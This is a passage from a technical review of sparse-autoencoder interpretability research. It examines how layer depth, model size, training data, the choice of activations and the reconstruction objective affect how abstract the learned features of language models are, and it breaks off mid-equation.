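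The choice of SAE also mattered. Deleting a feature left its token's rank at that layer largely intact for 96% to 98% of the Llama Scope features, compared with 62% to 71% of the Gemma Scope features in the two Gemma 2 models. The activation-based method found 46 times as many single-token features with Gemma Scope as with Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues explain that Llama Scope's developers converted its SAEs to another activation function after training, which changed the activations. The direction-based method found 2,872 single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B, so a near-zero count by the activation-based method doesn't mean that a model lacks token features.

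### Features that fire on many tokens

A count of single-token features leaves out most of a dictionary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite extreme in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. There are few of them, roughly 100 out of 16,384 in the last layer, but they are often among the features active on a token.

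In the early layers, many of the frequent features follow the structure of the text. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, mostly before layer 10, and others fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not on words like "the" and "in". In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found features that stay active for long stretches and seem to follow the current topic. In the last layer, about a fifth of the frequent features raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter, such as R.

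The middle-layer features are semantic, but they don't fit the definition of an abstract feature because their meaning changes from text to text. One pair of features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such features while the model generated text, then asked another language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, 2% to 5% of judgments were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

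The last-layer features are easiest to describe by the tokens they make more likely, like the "action features" in the one-layer model. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar shift toward output in Gemma-3-4B. In its test sentences, the number of features that responded to the upcoming noun rose from about 1,500 in layer 17 to 3,500 in layer 24 and then stayed level. The researchers interpret this as the point where the model starts to select its next word.

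The shift from structure to meaning to output matches the stages described by Lad and colleagues, who had suggested that SAEs might be used to test their account. But Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the frequent features, and they studied the layers of only one model in detail.

### Overlap between languages

The most direct evidence on abstraction comes from running the same sentences in different languages and seeing which features stay active. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) did this with 300 sentences in all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two versions of a sentence, their overlap is

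$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. When the language, script and wording all changed and only the meaning stayed the same, the overlap averaged 0.39 over all layers, against a baseline of 0.13. It dropped in the first layer or two, climbed to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declined.

If each version of a sentence activates 100 features, an overlap of 0.57 means the two versions share about 73 of them, 0.39 means about 56, and the baseline of 0.13 means about 23. The method is similar to the translation test described earlier, but it measures the share of active features rather than the share of the dictionary.

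Three studies of other models find a similar rise and fall, with different measures:

- In Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by 9 to 15 languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers, and features specific to one language in the middle to late layers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025).
- *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) studied single neurons in BLOOM-560M, a model with 24 layers. The neurons for a concept overlapped most between languages in layers 10 to 17. Early neurons also looked specific to concepts, probably because related words share pieces of spelling, but they overlapped much less.
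- Some models send each token through a few specialized blocks called experts. In two of them, *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) found that languages share experts to a moderate degree in the shallow layers, most in the middle, and hardly at all in the deep layers.

That agreement is more convincing than any individual result, since a quirk of one SAE or one model couldn't produce it. The studies differ on exactly where abstraction peaks, but none found the peak in the last layers. Abstraction therefore doesn't keep rising with depth, contrary to what the 2021 description suggests. The rise in token entropy that Heap and colleagues found is consistent with this, since a late feature may fire on many different tokens that all precede the same word.

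*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a pattern that fits less well. Its SAE selects which layer's activations to use for each token. For features that represent a concept across different words, 74.7% of the selections were from layers 3 to 5, only 1.5% from layers 6 to 8, and 23.8% from layers 9 to 11. A mixed group of token-level, syntactic and noisy features came most often from the deepest layers (40.1%). If the model has 12 layers, as the numbering suggests, layers 3 to 5 are its second quarter, which isn't far from the lower-middle peak in Gemma-3-27B. The deep token-level features could be promoting particular tokens. It is harder to explain why so few concept features came from layers 6 to 8, though a concept may also be present in layers that the SAE didn't select.

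Descriptions of features also seem to become more abstract with depth, but this is weaker evidence. In a model that takes both text and images, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) found that descriptions of language features included words such as "assistant" and "helpful" at layer 5, and "theme" and "betrayal" at layer 20. For image features, the words included "vehicle" at layer 5, and "foot" and "head" at layer 20, which are hardly more abstract.

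### A model with no middle layer

The one-layer model's only layer is both first and last, so it has no counterpart to the layers where this overlap peaks. Its features can combine a token with context from nearby words, like the "evidence" and "special" features in GPT-2 Small, but they also have to make particular next tokens more likely, like the last-layer features in Gemma-2-2B. In the open models, features at both ends of the network tend to be tied to tokens, either the ones the model is reading or the ones it is about to predict.

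If Sonnet resembles the open models, its middle layer is close to where features shared between languages are most common, and SAEs trained on its first or last layer would probably have yielded fewer features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They might still have yielded some, since OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary had multilingual features even though it was trained on a layer about as deep as those where Lad and colleagues found the most prediction neurons in smaller models. The layer probably has more effect on how common abstract features are than on whether a large model has any.

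None of these studies measures how much of the contrast between the 2023 and 2024 results is due to the layer. One could train SAEs with identical settings on the first, middle and last layers of an open model and compare them as proposed earlier. But the first layer of a deep model prepares information for later layers, so it could contain features that would be useless in a one-layer model. A comparison between layers would then understate the difference that depth makes.

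## The effect of the model's depth and size

Claude 3 Sonnet has more layers and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the one-layer model, and almost certainly broader training data. Each difference could make features more abstract. Extra layers let a model build later steps of its computation on earlier ones. Extra parameters let it store more words, facts and distinctions at each step. Training data limits what a model can learn, so one trained on no Chinese can't connect an English word with its Chinese equivalent.

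Companies usually increase all three together, so their effects are hard to separate. A few studies hold one of them roughly fixed, and we can work out some of the limits of a single layer on paper.

### What a single layer can compute

One layer is enough to recognize a topic. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_j \alpha_j V\mathbf{x}_j$$

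where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the starting vector of token $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the weight that the head gives it, and $V$ is a matrix belonging to the head. As with the detector for "the" in mathematics, words such as "theorem" and "proof" can each add a little evidence to this sum, in almost any order, and the MLP can respond once the total passes a threshold.

This is limiting because every $\mathbf{x}_j$ still represents a single token, which no earlier layer has combined with its neighbors. Suppose a tokenizer splits "understate" into "under" and "state", and the German "untertreiben", which means roughly the same, into "unter" and "treiben". An abstract feature for playing something down should respond to both words, and the model should be able to use it later in the text.

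Two texts may be identical except that one has "understate" and "overtake" where the other has "overstate" and "undertake". Both contain the pieces "under", "over", "state" and "take". If the head ignores position, its sum at the end of both texts is the same, so no feature there can distinguish the text with "understate" from the one with "overstate". The same problem arises in German, where "untertreiben" (to understate) and "übernehmen" (to take over) contain the same pieces as "übertreiben" (to exaggerate) and "unternehmen" (to undertake).

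With information about position, a large enough MLP in a one-layer model could detect a word split into "under" and "state", but it would have to check separately for the tokens at positions 10 and 11, at 11 and 12, and so on, and do the same for every other word. A two-layer model can combine the tokens once, at the word's own position, and retrieve the result in the second layer.

A one-layer model can also combine the tokens of a word such as "understate". At "state", attention brings in "under" from the previous position, and the MLP detects the pair just as it detects "the" in mathematics. One feature could cover both "under" + "state" and its German equivalent, "unter" + "treiben". But such a feature acts almost directly on the prediction of the next token, which will be English in one case and German in the other. The model would need other features to select the language, so joining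 the two words would help little.

Several theorems make the cost of working in one step precise. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers function composition, where a text lists facts of two kinds, such as who each person's mother is and where each woman works, and then asks where one person's mother works. If each list covers $n$ people, a single layer with $H$ heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number cannot answer reliably when

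$$H(d+1)p < n \log n$$

The left side is an upper limit on how much information the heads can pass along, and the right side is roughly how much information is needed to write down one of the lists.

The theorem applies only to sufficiently long lists. The one-layer model has $d = 128$. If it had four heads and 16 bits per number (both invented figures), the left side would be 8,256, and the theorem would apply only to lists of about 850 people or more. The model may still fail on shorter lists for other reasons.

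A second group of results concerns induction, which means predicting B when the current token is A and "A B" occurred earlier. Two layers make this easy because the first can label each token with the one before it, and the second can then find the token labeled A. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model needs to be. According to a summary of earlier work in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), the product of the one-layer model's number of heads, dimension and precision has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes a similar limit for checking whether brackets are properly nested.

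These are all worst-case results about exact answers, and they don't show which features training will produce. But Sonnet's addition feature depends on this kind of composition. When "bar" only calls a second function, the model has to get from the name "bar" to the second function, and then to what that function does.

### An eight-layer model

In January 2024, between the two main studies, Anthropic published a short note on dictionaries for an eight-layer transformer. It is the closest thing to a controlled step from one study to the other, because the researchers had more layers to choose from, and presumably more parameters, but still used MLP activations and had not yet moved to the residual stream.

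The features in the final layer looked quite similar to those in the one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on single tokens, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract features, such as one for text with strong emotions. Layers 4 to 6 seemed to the researchers to have the most high-level features, though they had not counted carefully.

They published a list of 36 features from layers 2 to 7. The next table sorts them by label. Layer 7 is evidently the last, counting from 0.

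| Layer | Features listed | Tied to one token | Examples of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | Causes of death; countries taking actions |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | Body language; progressive political messages |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | Conflicts between people; nonverbal communication |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | Hebrew; Swedish; base62; mathematical typesetting |

The features listed for layer 7, which include scripts, formats and encoded strings, closely resemble those in the one-layer study. In layer 6, most features concern what a passage is about. Layers 4 and 5 are mixed, with two-thirds of the features each tied to a single token. But the contexts of these token-in-context features are often less superficial than "mathematics" or "HTML". One fires on "him" in emotionally intense settings, and another on "called" when someone is speaking in anger.

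The researchers were looking mainly for features relevant to safety, which partly explains why so many involve violence and strong emotion. They compared their labels to a biologist's field notes and were less confident in them than in their interpretations of the features they had examined closely in 2023. They report no paraphrase or translation tests, so the feature for strong negative emotions might depend on specific angry and sad words. Because they were looking for unusual features, the table doesn't show how common each kind of feature is.

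Even so, the note suggests that neither the residual stream nor a model of Sonnet's size is necessary for features that go beyond tokens and formats. The similarity between the last layer and the one-layer model also fits the idea that having to predict the next token directly keeps features simple.

The note can't separate the effect of more layers from the effect of more parameters, and it gives neither the model's width nor the sizes of the dictionaries. A cleaner test, which nobody seems to have published, would be to train a wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one with the same number of parameters on the same text, and compare dictionaries of the same size trained on each.

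### Small models with many layers

Abstract features do not seem to require a very large model. The smallest relevant example is Pythia-70m, which has six layers and 70 million parameters. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports features in it for singular and plural nouns and verbs. The model seems to use the same features to produce single-token singular verbs and the last token of multi-token ones. How it produces the earlier tokens remains unclear.

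Grammatical number applies to thousands of words, so features that represent it aren't token features. But it is a simple abstraction, because English usually marks number in the word itself, and a model could often identify it by memorizing which tokens are plural. The researchers' method for finding number features failed on two much larger models, so their work can't be used to compare these features across model sizes.

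Google's Gemma 3 models allow a better comparison. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* runs the same test on the versions with 1 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters; the previous section discussed the 27-billion results. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection for Gemma 3, and each has 16,384 features. Because the models have different numbers of layers, from about 25 to 62, the study compares them at the same relative depth.

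At all three model sizes, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share far more active features than unrelated sentences do, although the curves are noisier in the 1-billion-parameter model. The study also varies one property at a time. In every model, changing only the script (Serbian in Latin or Cyrillic letters) affects the features less than changing the language does. A model therefore doesn't need to be as large as Sonnet to have features that remain active when text is translated into another script.

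It is less clear whether sharing increases with model size. The study gives averages for the largest Gemma model but only curves for the two smaller ones. All three dictionaries also have the same number of features, so each feature has to cover more in the larger model, and Google trained the larger models on more text. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, the average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. That difference shouldn't be read as an effect of size, because the Llama test used a different family of SAEs and other factors can change the numbers considerably.

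Another measure does change with size. Many context and abstract features should stay relevant over several tokens, while a token feature is relevant only for a moment. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE in which each feature keeps some of its earlier activation:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's new activation at token $t$, $h_t$ is the value that the decoder uses, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns separately for each feature. A high $\lambda$ means that retaining the feature helps rebuild later activations.

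They trained such dictionaries, again with 16,384 features each, on ten models. In the Pythia family, the median $\lambda$ rose from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. The rank correlation between size and median $\lambda$ was 0.89 for the seven Pythia models and 0.93 for all ten. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so broader data can't explain the trend among them.

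The typical feature is still short-lived. With $\lambda = 0.338$, about 11% of an activation remains after two tokens and 4% after three. Even at the 95th percentile of the largest Pythia model, where $\lambda$ is 0.622, less than 10% remains after five tokens. A feature can also persist because it follows a format such as base64, so persistence, like entropy, is not a direct measure of abstraction.

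The fixed dictionary size is a bigger problem. The expansion factor falls from about 21 in the smallest Pythia model to about 3 in the largest. A dictionary that is small relative to the model may have to use broader features, which probably last longer, so some of the trend could come from the dictionaries. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more features to long-range context, but leave this for others to test. Cho and colleagues report a smaller share of single-token features in larger models, which is consistent with this suggestion but subject to the counting problems already described.

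### Sharing between languages in a small model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) makes the most direct claim that abstraction grows with model size. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later and lighter model than Claude 3 Sonnet, using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features are trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute from the residual stream.

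One example shows steps that a single layer can't separate. Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In French, the model first combined the pieces of "contraire" ("opposite"), which activated features for that concept that also respond in other languages. Features in the middle layers then represented the request for an antonym, and later features represented largeness. Finally, language-specific features selected the word. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

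To test this account, the researchers suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation, but the operation evidently didn't depend on the language of the prompt used to find it.

To see how general the sharing is, they had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded every feature that fired anywhere in a paragraph and measured the overlap between versions in two languages, using the same ratio as the Gemma 3 study. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. They did this for Haiku and a smaller model.

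In both models, features near the beginning and end were highly specific to one language, and features in the middle were shared more. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than the smaller model's. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's public summary, Haiku's proportion of shared features is more than twice the smaller model's.

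The large improvement for Chinese makes the result stronger evidence about meaning, because similar spellings can't explain much of the overlap there. If Haiku's advantage had come only from recognizing more word pieces, it should not have been largest for Chinese.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, however, and these two differ in more than one respect. Haiku's size is unpublished, and it may also have trained on more or better Chinese text. A small model that handles Chinese poorly will represent little meaning that Chinese and English could share, whether it has too few parameters or saw too few examples. The measured overlap would also be lower if the smaller model's dictionary captured its activations less well or split them more finely, even if the model itself shared just as much.

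In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the overlap score also rises with the length of the text. To test whether accidental activations were inflating the score, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more, even though they weren't longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less. Accidental activations should have affected both positions equally, so the researchers concluded that the model probably builds up a fuller representation as it processes the text. Part of Haiku's lead could therefore come from better use of context, which would be a real benefit of a stronger model. But the figures can't be compared directly with those for Gemma 3, which come from the final token of single sentences.

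### What the training data explains

The one-layer model had little opportunity to learn languages other than English. For example, only about 130 million of its training tokens were in Arabic script. It learned to recognize the script, but even with more layers it would probably have learned little about what Arabic sentences mean. Some of the contrast with Sonnet's multilingual features therefore probably comes from the training data.

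Still, a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mixture of languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared two 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3-8B was trained mainly on English, while Aya-23-8B was built to support 23 languages. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer (layer 16) of each model, also using mostly English text.

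The researchers first trained simple classifiers to read grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense from the same activations, with one classifier for each property and language. They then estimated which SAE features influenced each classifier most and compared the top 32 between languages. Up to half were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' performance for Llama to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

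The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, apart from a few properties, so at this size a deliberately multilingual training set made little difference to how much grammar the languages shared. Llama 3's training data was mainly English, but Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Even a 5% share of other languages would be 750 billion tokens, several times the one-layer model's entire training set. The balance between languages may therefore matter little once a model has seen enough of each, though a model may still need some data in languages other than English.

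In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) varied the data more directly by training their own models on different mixtures of languages. They too found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers.

Data has a clearer effect on how wide a range of inputs a particular feature fires on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* selected features in Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning. It then tested them on other versions of the same sentence. At layer 53 of 62, the features failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian versions in Latin letters and 35% of Serbian versions in Cyrillic.

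The model, its depth and the dictionary are the same in all three cases, and the two Serbian versions differ only in script. Failures are more common in languages and scripts with less estimated training text. Serbian is at some disadvantage because the selection used English and Russian, but this can't explain the gap between the two scripts. Inaccurate labels also account for some of the failures. In a manual check of 60 failures, the concept named in the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, so the feature had often been responding to something else. Even so, a feature that counts as abstract in well-covered languages may work poorly in others, and a bigger model won't necessarily change that.

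Sonnet can respond to a photograph because Anthropic trained it on images. Extra layers would not have given the text-only model this ability, so responses to images aren't evidence for the effect of depth or size. However, training on images doesn't explain why a photograph and a name activate the same feature, since a model could in principle represent pictures and words separately.

Differences in the languages and images used for training cannot explain the features for code errors and addition. These features require training on code, and The Pile contains plenty of it, as the one-layer model's features for HTML and software licenses show. The one-layer model's training text included functions and mistakes, but the model lacked the layers to connect a name to its definition, and perhaps also the neurons to store the information in that definition.

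## The effect of the activations chosen and of the training objective

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on MLP activations, while Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream. An SAE can describe only what is in its input vectors, so this difference could have changed the features even if the two models had been identical. Both studies also trained the SAE to reconstruct each token's activation separately, and several later papers argue that this objective favors features for particular tokens in any model.

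### What the residual stream still carries

The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding, $\mathbf{e}$. Unless a later block cancels it, $\mathbf{e}$ stays in the stream, and an SAE trained there has to reconstruct it along with everything else. Since $\mathbf{e}$ is the same every time the token occurs, a token feature is an obvious way to do that. MLP activations contain the token's identity only to the extent that neurons respond to it.

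Other things being equal, a residual-stream dictionary should have more token features than an MLP dictionary from the same layer. If so, switching from MLP to residual-stream activations reduced the share of abstract features in Sonnet's dictionaries, and the two studies would have differed even more if Anthropic had used MLP activations in both. But the outputs of many blocks may swamp $\mathbf{e}$ by the middle of a deep model. The residual stream also adds together the parts of a concept that several MLPs compute separately, which could make abstract features easier to find. Anthropic chose the residual stream partly because it combines these parts.

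Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured how much information about the current token remains in the residual stream. They compared the residual stream at the end of about 38,000 passages with the vectors that the model produces when it reads single tokens without context. In every layer of every model they tried, the closest of these vectors belonged to the passage's last token, or a variant of it, more than 20% of the time. The rate expected by chance is far below 1%, since the models have vocabularies of at least 50,000 tokens.

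The match became much better after the researchers trained a separate vector for each token (the method is described below). In the comments on an earlier forum version of *Tokenized SAEs*, they report that the closest trained vector identified the last token exactly in 98% of cases at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and 88% at layer 10.

So the current token remains easy to identify deep into a small model. It may not make up most of the activation, though, because even a small component can identify a token if it always points the same way. Dooms and Wilhelm also found that the last three tokens of a passage are generally enough to approximate the direction of the full activation in GPT-2 Small. They caution that this approximation doesn't reproduce the model's predictions, which evidently depend on what it leaves out.

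### MLP and residual-stream dictionaries in small models

Smith trained SAEs on the MLP activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M and on the residual stream after that layer. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* reports more than 600 features in the MLP activations, and the follow-up, *really strong features found in residual stream* (2023), reports more than 3,000 in the residual stream. Most of the residual stream features fired on one word or a few related ones, such as "not" and "'t", and deleting them mainly changed the model's predictions of which token follows which. Smith also shows some exceptions that seemed more interesting, including features for German text, the layout of Stack Exchange questions, words in title case and last names.

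None of the exceptions is clearly abstract, since each could depend on a script, a format or a set of names. Yet the dictionary comes from layer 2 (counting from 0), the third of six, so its relative depth is about 0.5, as in the Sonnet study. Reading the residual stream halfway through a model evidently isn't enough to produce mostly abstract features. However, the passages were only 25 tokens long, which gave the model little context.

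Smith didn't sort the MLP features by kind, so we can't tell from the two posts which activations give the larger share of token features. The difference in numbers may have more to do with how well the training worked. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports "mixed success" with MLP activations, because many features never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score. Results were better in the early layers, and also with SAEs whose encoder and decoder had separate weights.

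The same paper lists the first five features of a residual-stream dictionary for layer 1, in an arbitrary order, so they were not chosen for being interesting. GPT-4 described them as parts of names, actions performed by a subject or object, words beginning with "w", the number 5, and legal terms. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the activations it predicts and the real ones. The descriptions for "w" and 5 scored 0.55 and 0.57. The two that sound most conceptual, legal terms and actions, scored lowest, at 0.19 and −0.11, though five features are too few for a percentage.

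Token features also appear in the residual streams of larger models. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a Gemma Scope feature in Gemma-2-2B for "The" at the start of a sentence. Neuronpedia, a public browser for SAE features, lists a feature from layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B that fires on the word "strong" and its variations, according to its machine-written label.

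Single examples can't show whether the residual stream has more such features than the MLPs. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope allow a direct test because both include dictionaries for the MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer. Someone could draw 200 random features from each of the two dictionaries for the same layer and sort them by kind. The comparison with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study would still be imperfect, because they used the MLP's neuron activations, while these dictionaries use the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

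### What transcoders find in the middle layers

A transcoder resembles an SAE but has a different target. It reads the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ as it enters an MLP, activates a few features, and uses them to imitate what the MLP produces:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The residual stream carries the token's embedding past the MLP, so a feature that only copies the current token doesn't help a transcoder predict the MLP's output. A token feature is useful only where the MLP computes something specific to that token.

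Transcoders are therefore useful for checking whether MLPs in a deep model handle abstract concepts. The features for antonyms and largeness in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which worked in English, French and Chinese, came from a cross-layer transcoder. Harrasse and colleagues used the same method to find features shared between languages in their own models. The eight-layer model in Anthropic's 2024 note also had features for strong emotions and conflict in its MLP activations.

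These results make it unlikely that the one-layer features were simple just because they came from an MLP. The transcoder evidence is a little indirect, since a transcoder's features read the residual stream and some of their breadth may come from what attention and earlier layers wrote there. The eight-layer note doesn't have that problem. Together with Smith's finding of mostly single-word features halfway through Pythia-70M, it suggests that the switch to the residual stream explains little of the rise in abstraction, and may even have made that rise smaller.

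### What rebuilding each token rewards

Anthropic rewrote the SAE loss between the two studies, but the two versions favor the same features. Any feature from 2024, when directions could have any length, can be converted to one with a direction of length 1, as in 2023:

$$f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \bigl(f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2\bigr)\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2}$$

Both sides contribute the same vector to the reconstruction, and the 2024 penalty on the left equals the 2023 penalty on the right. Subtracting $\mathbf{b}$ before encoding only shifts the encoder's constants. Averaging the error instead of summing it, or rescaling all the activations, has the same effect as changing $\lambda$. Training might still reach a better solution with one version than with the other, but rewriting the loss adds no incentive to learn abstract features.

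Both versions do share a preference for features that are frequent and strong. Suppose a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others, is present with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Without a feature for it, the SAE makes a squared error of $a^2$ each time. With a feature of activation $f$, the cost is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest when $f = a - \lambda/2$. Averaged over all tokens, the feature saves

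$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

and nothing otherwise. Take an invented case with $\lambda = 0.4$. A token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens has strength 1, and a concept present on one token in 10,000 has strength 0.5. The token feature saves 0.64 each time it fires and the concept feature saves 0.09. After allowing for frequency, the token feature is worth about 71 times as much, so a dictionary with limited room will include it first. TopK SAEs have no penalty, but they also do best by spending their few active features on whatever removes the most error.

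Abstract features can be as frequent as token features. For example, a topic that runs through one document in 1,000 is present about as often as a word that makes up 0.1% of the text. The training objective mostly disfavors ideas that are both rare and weakly represented, and it favors common words and word pairs such as "of the".

Dooms and Wilhelm found that some short sequences of tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. They also tested Joseph Bloom's widely used residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Common tokens had lower reconstruction errors than rare ones in layers 5, 8 and 11, and activated fewer features, as one would expect if the SAE had dedicated features to them. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in such dictionaries reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct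 common pairs.

### A lookup table for tokens

To see which features respond to a token without any context, Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 Small every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. At layer 8, 76% of the features in Bloom's dictionary fired on at least one token. For 39% of these features (about 30% of the whole dictionary), the token that activated the feature most strongly matched what it fired on in longer text. For 66% (about 50% of the dictionary), at least one of the tokens did.

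The 76% can't be read as the share of token features, because a feature for earthquakes in any wording should also fire on the word "earthquake" by itself, and a feature for Arabic script should fire on a lone Arabic letter. But Cho and colleagues, using a strict rule, found at most four single-token features in layer 8 of the same model. Dooms and Wilhelm's hand-sorted list of the dictionary's first 21 features is more informative than either figure. They labeled nine as responding to single tokens, including "Pier", "told" and "example", and four as responding to collections of tokens such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Most of the others depended on earlier words. If the order is arbitrary, nine out of 21 suggests a true share between about 24% and 63%.

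Their remedy gives the SAE the current token for free. They add a learned vector $\mathbf{T}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary to the decoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{T}_t$$

The encoder stays the same. Each $\mathbf{T}_t$ starts as half of the activation that the token produces without context, and training adjusts it. Because the table already rebuilds much of what a token always contributes, the strength $a$ left for a token feature to explain is small, so the feature lowers the training objective only a little, if at all.

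With the table, SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small matched ordinary ones in reconstruction with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, SAEs with the table reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster, and each training step took only 3% to 5% longer. Fewer than 5% of the features in SAEs with the table fired strongly on any single token without context. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% without the table and by 4.5% with it. At layer 20 the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%, though the researchers trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens.

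Dooms and Wilhelm then rated samples of 20 features without knowing which dictionary they came from. They scored consistency from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions) and complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

| Dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's public dictionary | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| L1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| L1 with token table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
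| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with token table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The ratings rise sharply with the table, but "complex" here mostly means longer than one token. Dooms and Wilhelm roughly sorted the first 25 or so features of the TopK dictionary that has a table, and only one, for movie storylines, followed the overall theme of a text. Others fired on the second half of a word, on phrases such as "shown that" and "found that", or on units after a number. One of their hand-picked examples looks more abstract: a hazard feature that fires on "injury", "fumes" and "asteroid showers". Removing the reward for single tokens seems mainly to have let the dictionary learn more features for short phrases, which are the next most common patterns. GPT-2 Small may also have few abstract features at layer 8 for any SAE to find.

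Part of the gain could come from the table's size. It adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features, and a commenter on the forum version asked for a comparison with an ordinary SAE of the same total size. According to the reply, a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features plus the table beat an ordinary one with about 49,000. However, the training used only 130 million tokens, and the larger dictionary was still improving slightly faster. In layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of the tokenized SAEs' features were dead.

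Another experiment shows that even a feature for a particular place relies on the current token as evidence, so one can't simply strip the token out. When the researchers removed the single-token directions from the encoder, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge tended to stop firing directly on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge".

### Rewarding features that last

Bhalla and colleagues start from the idea that the meaning of a text changes slowly from token to token, while grammar and word choice change quickly. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features, called "high-level" features, for slowly changing information. As in the earlier Matryoshka SAE, training pushes these features to reconstruct the activation as well as possible by themselves, and pushes the full dictionary to reconstruct it more accurately.

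The new part is a contrastive loss. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ be the activations of the high-level features at token $t$ of passage $i$, in a batch of $N$ passages, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The loss includes

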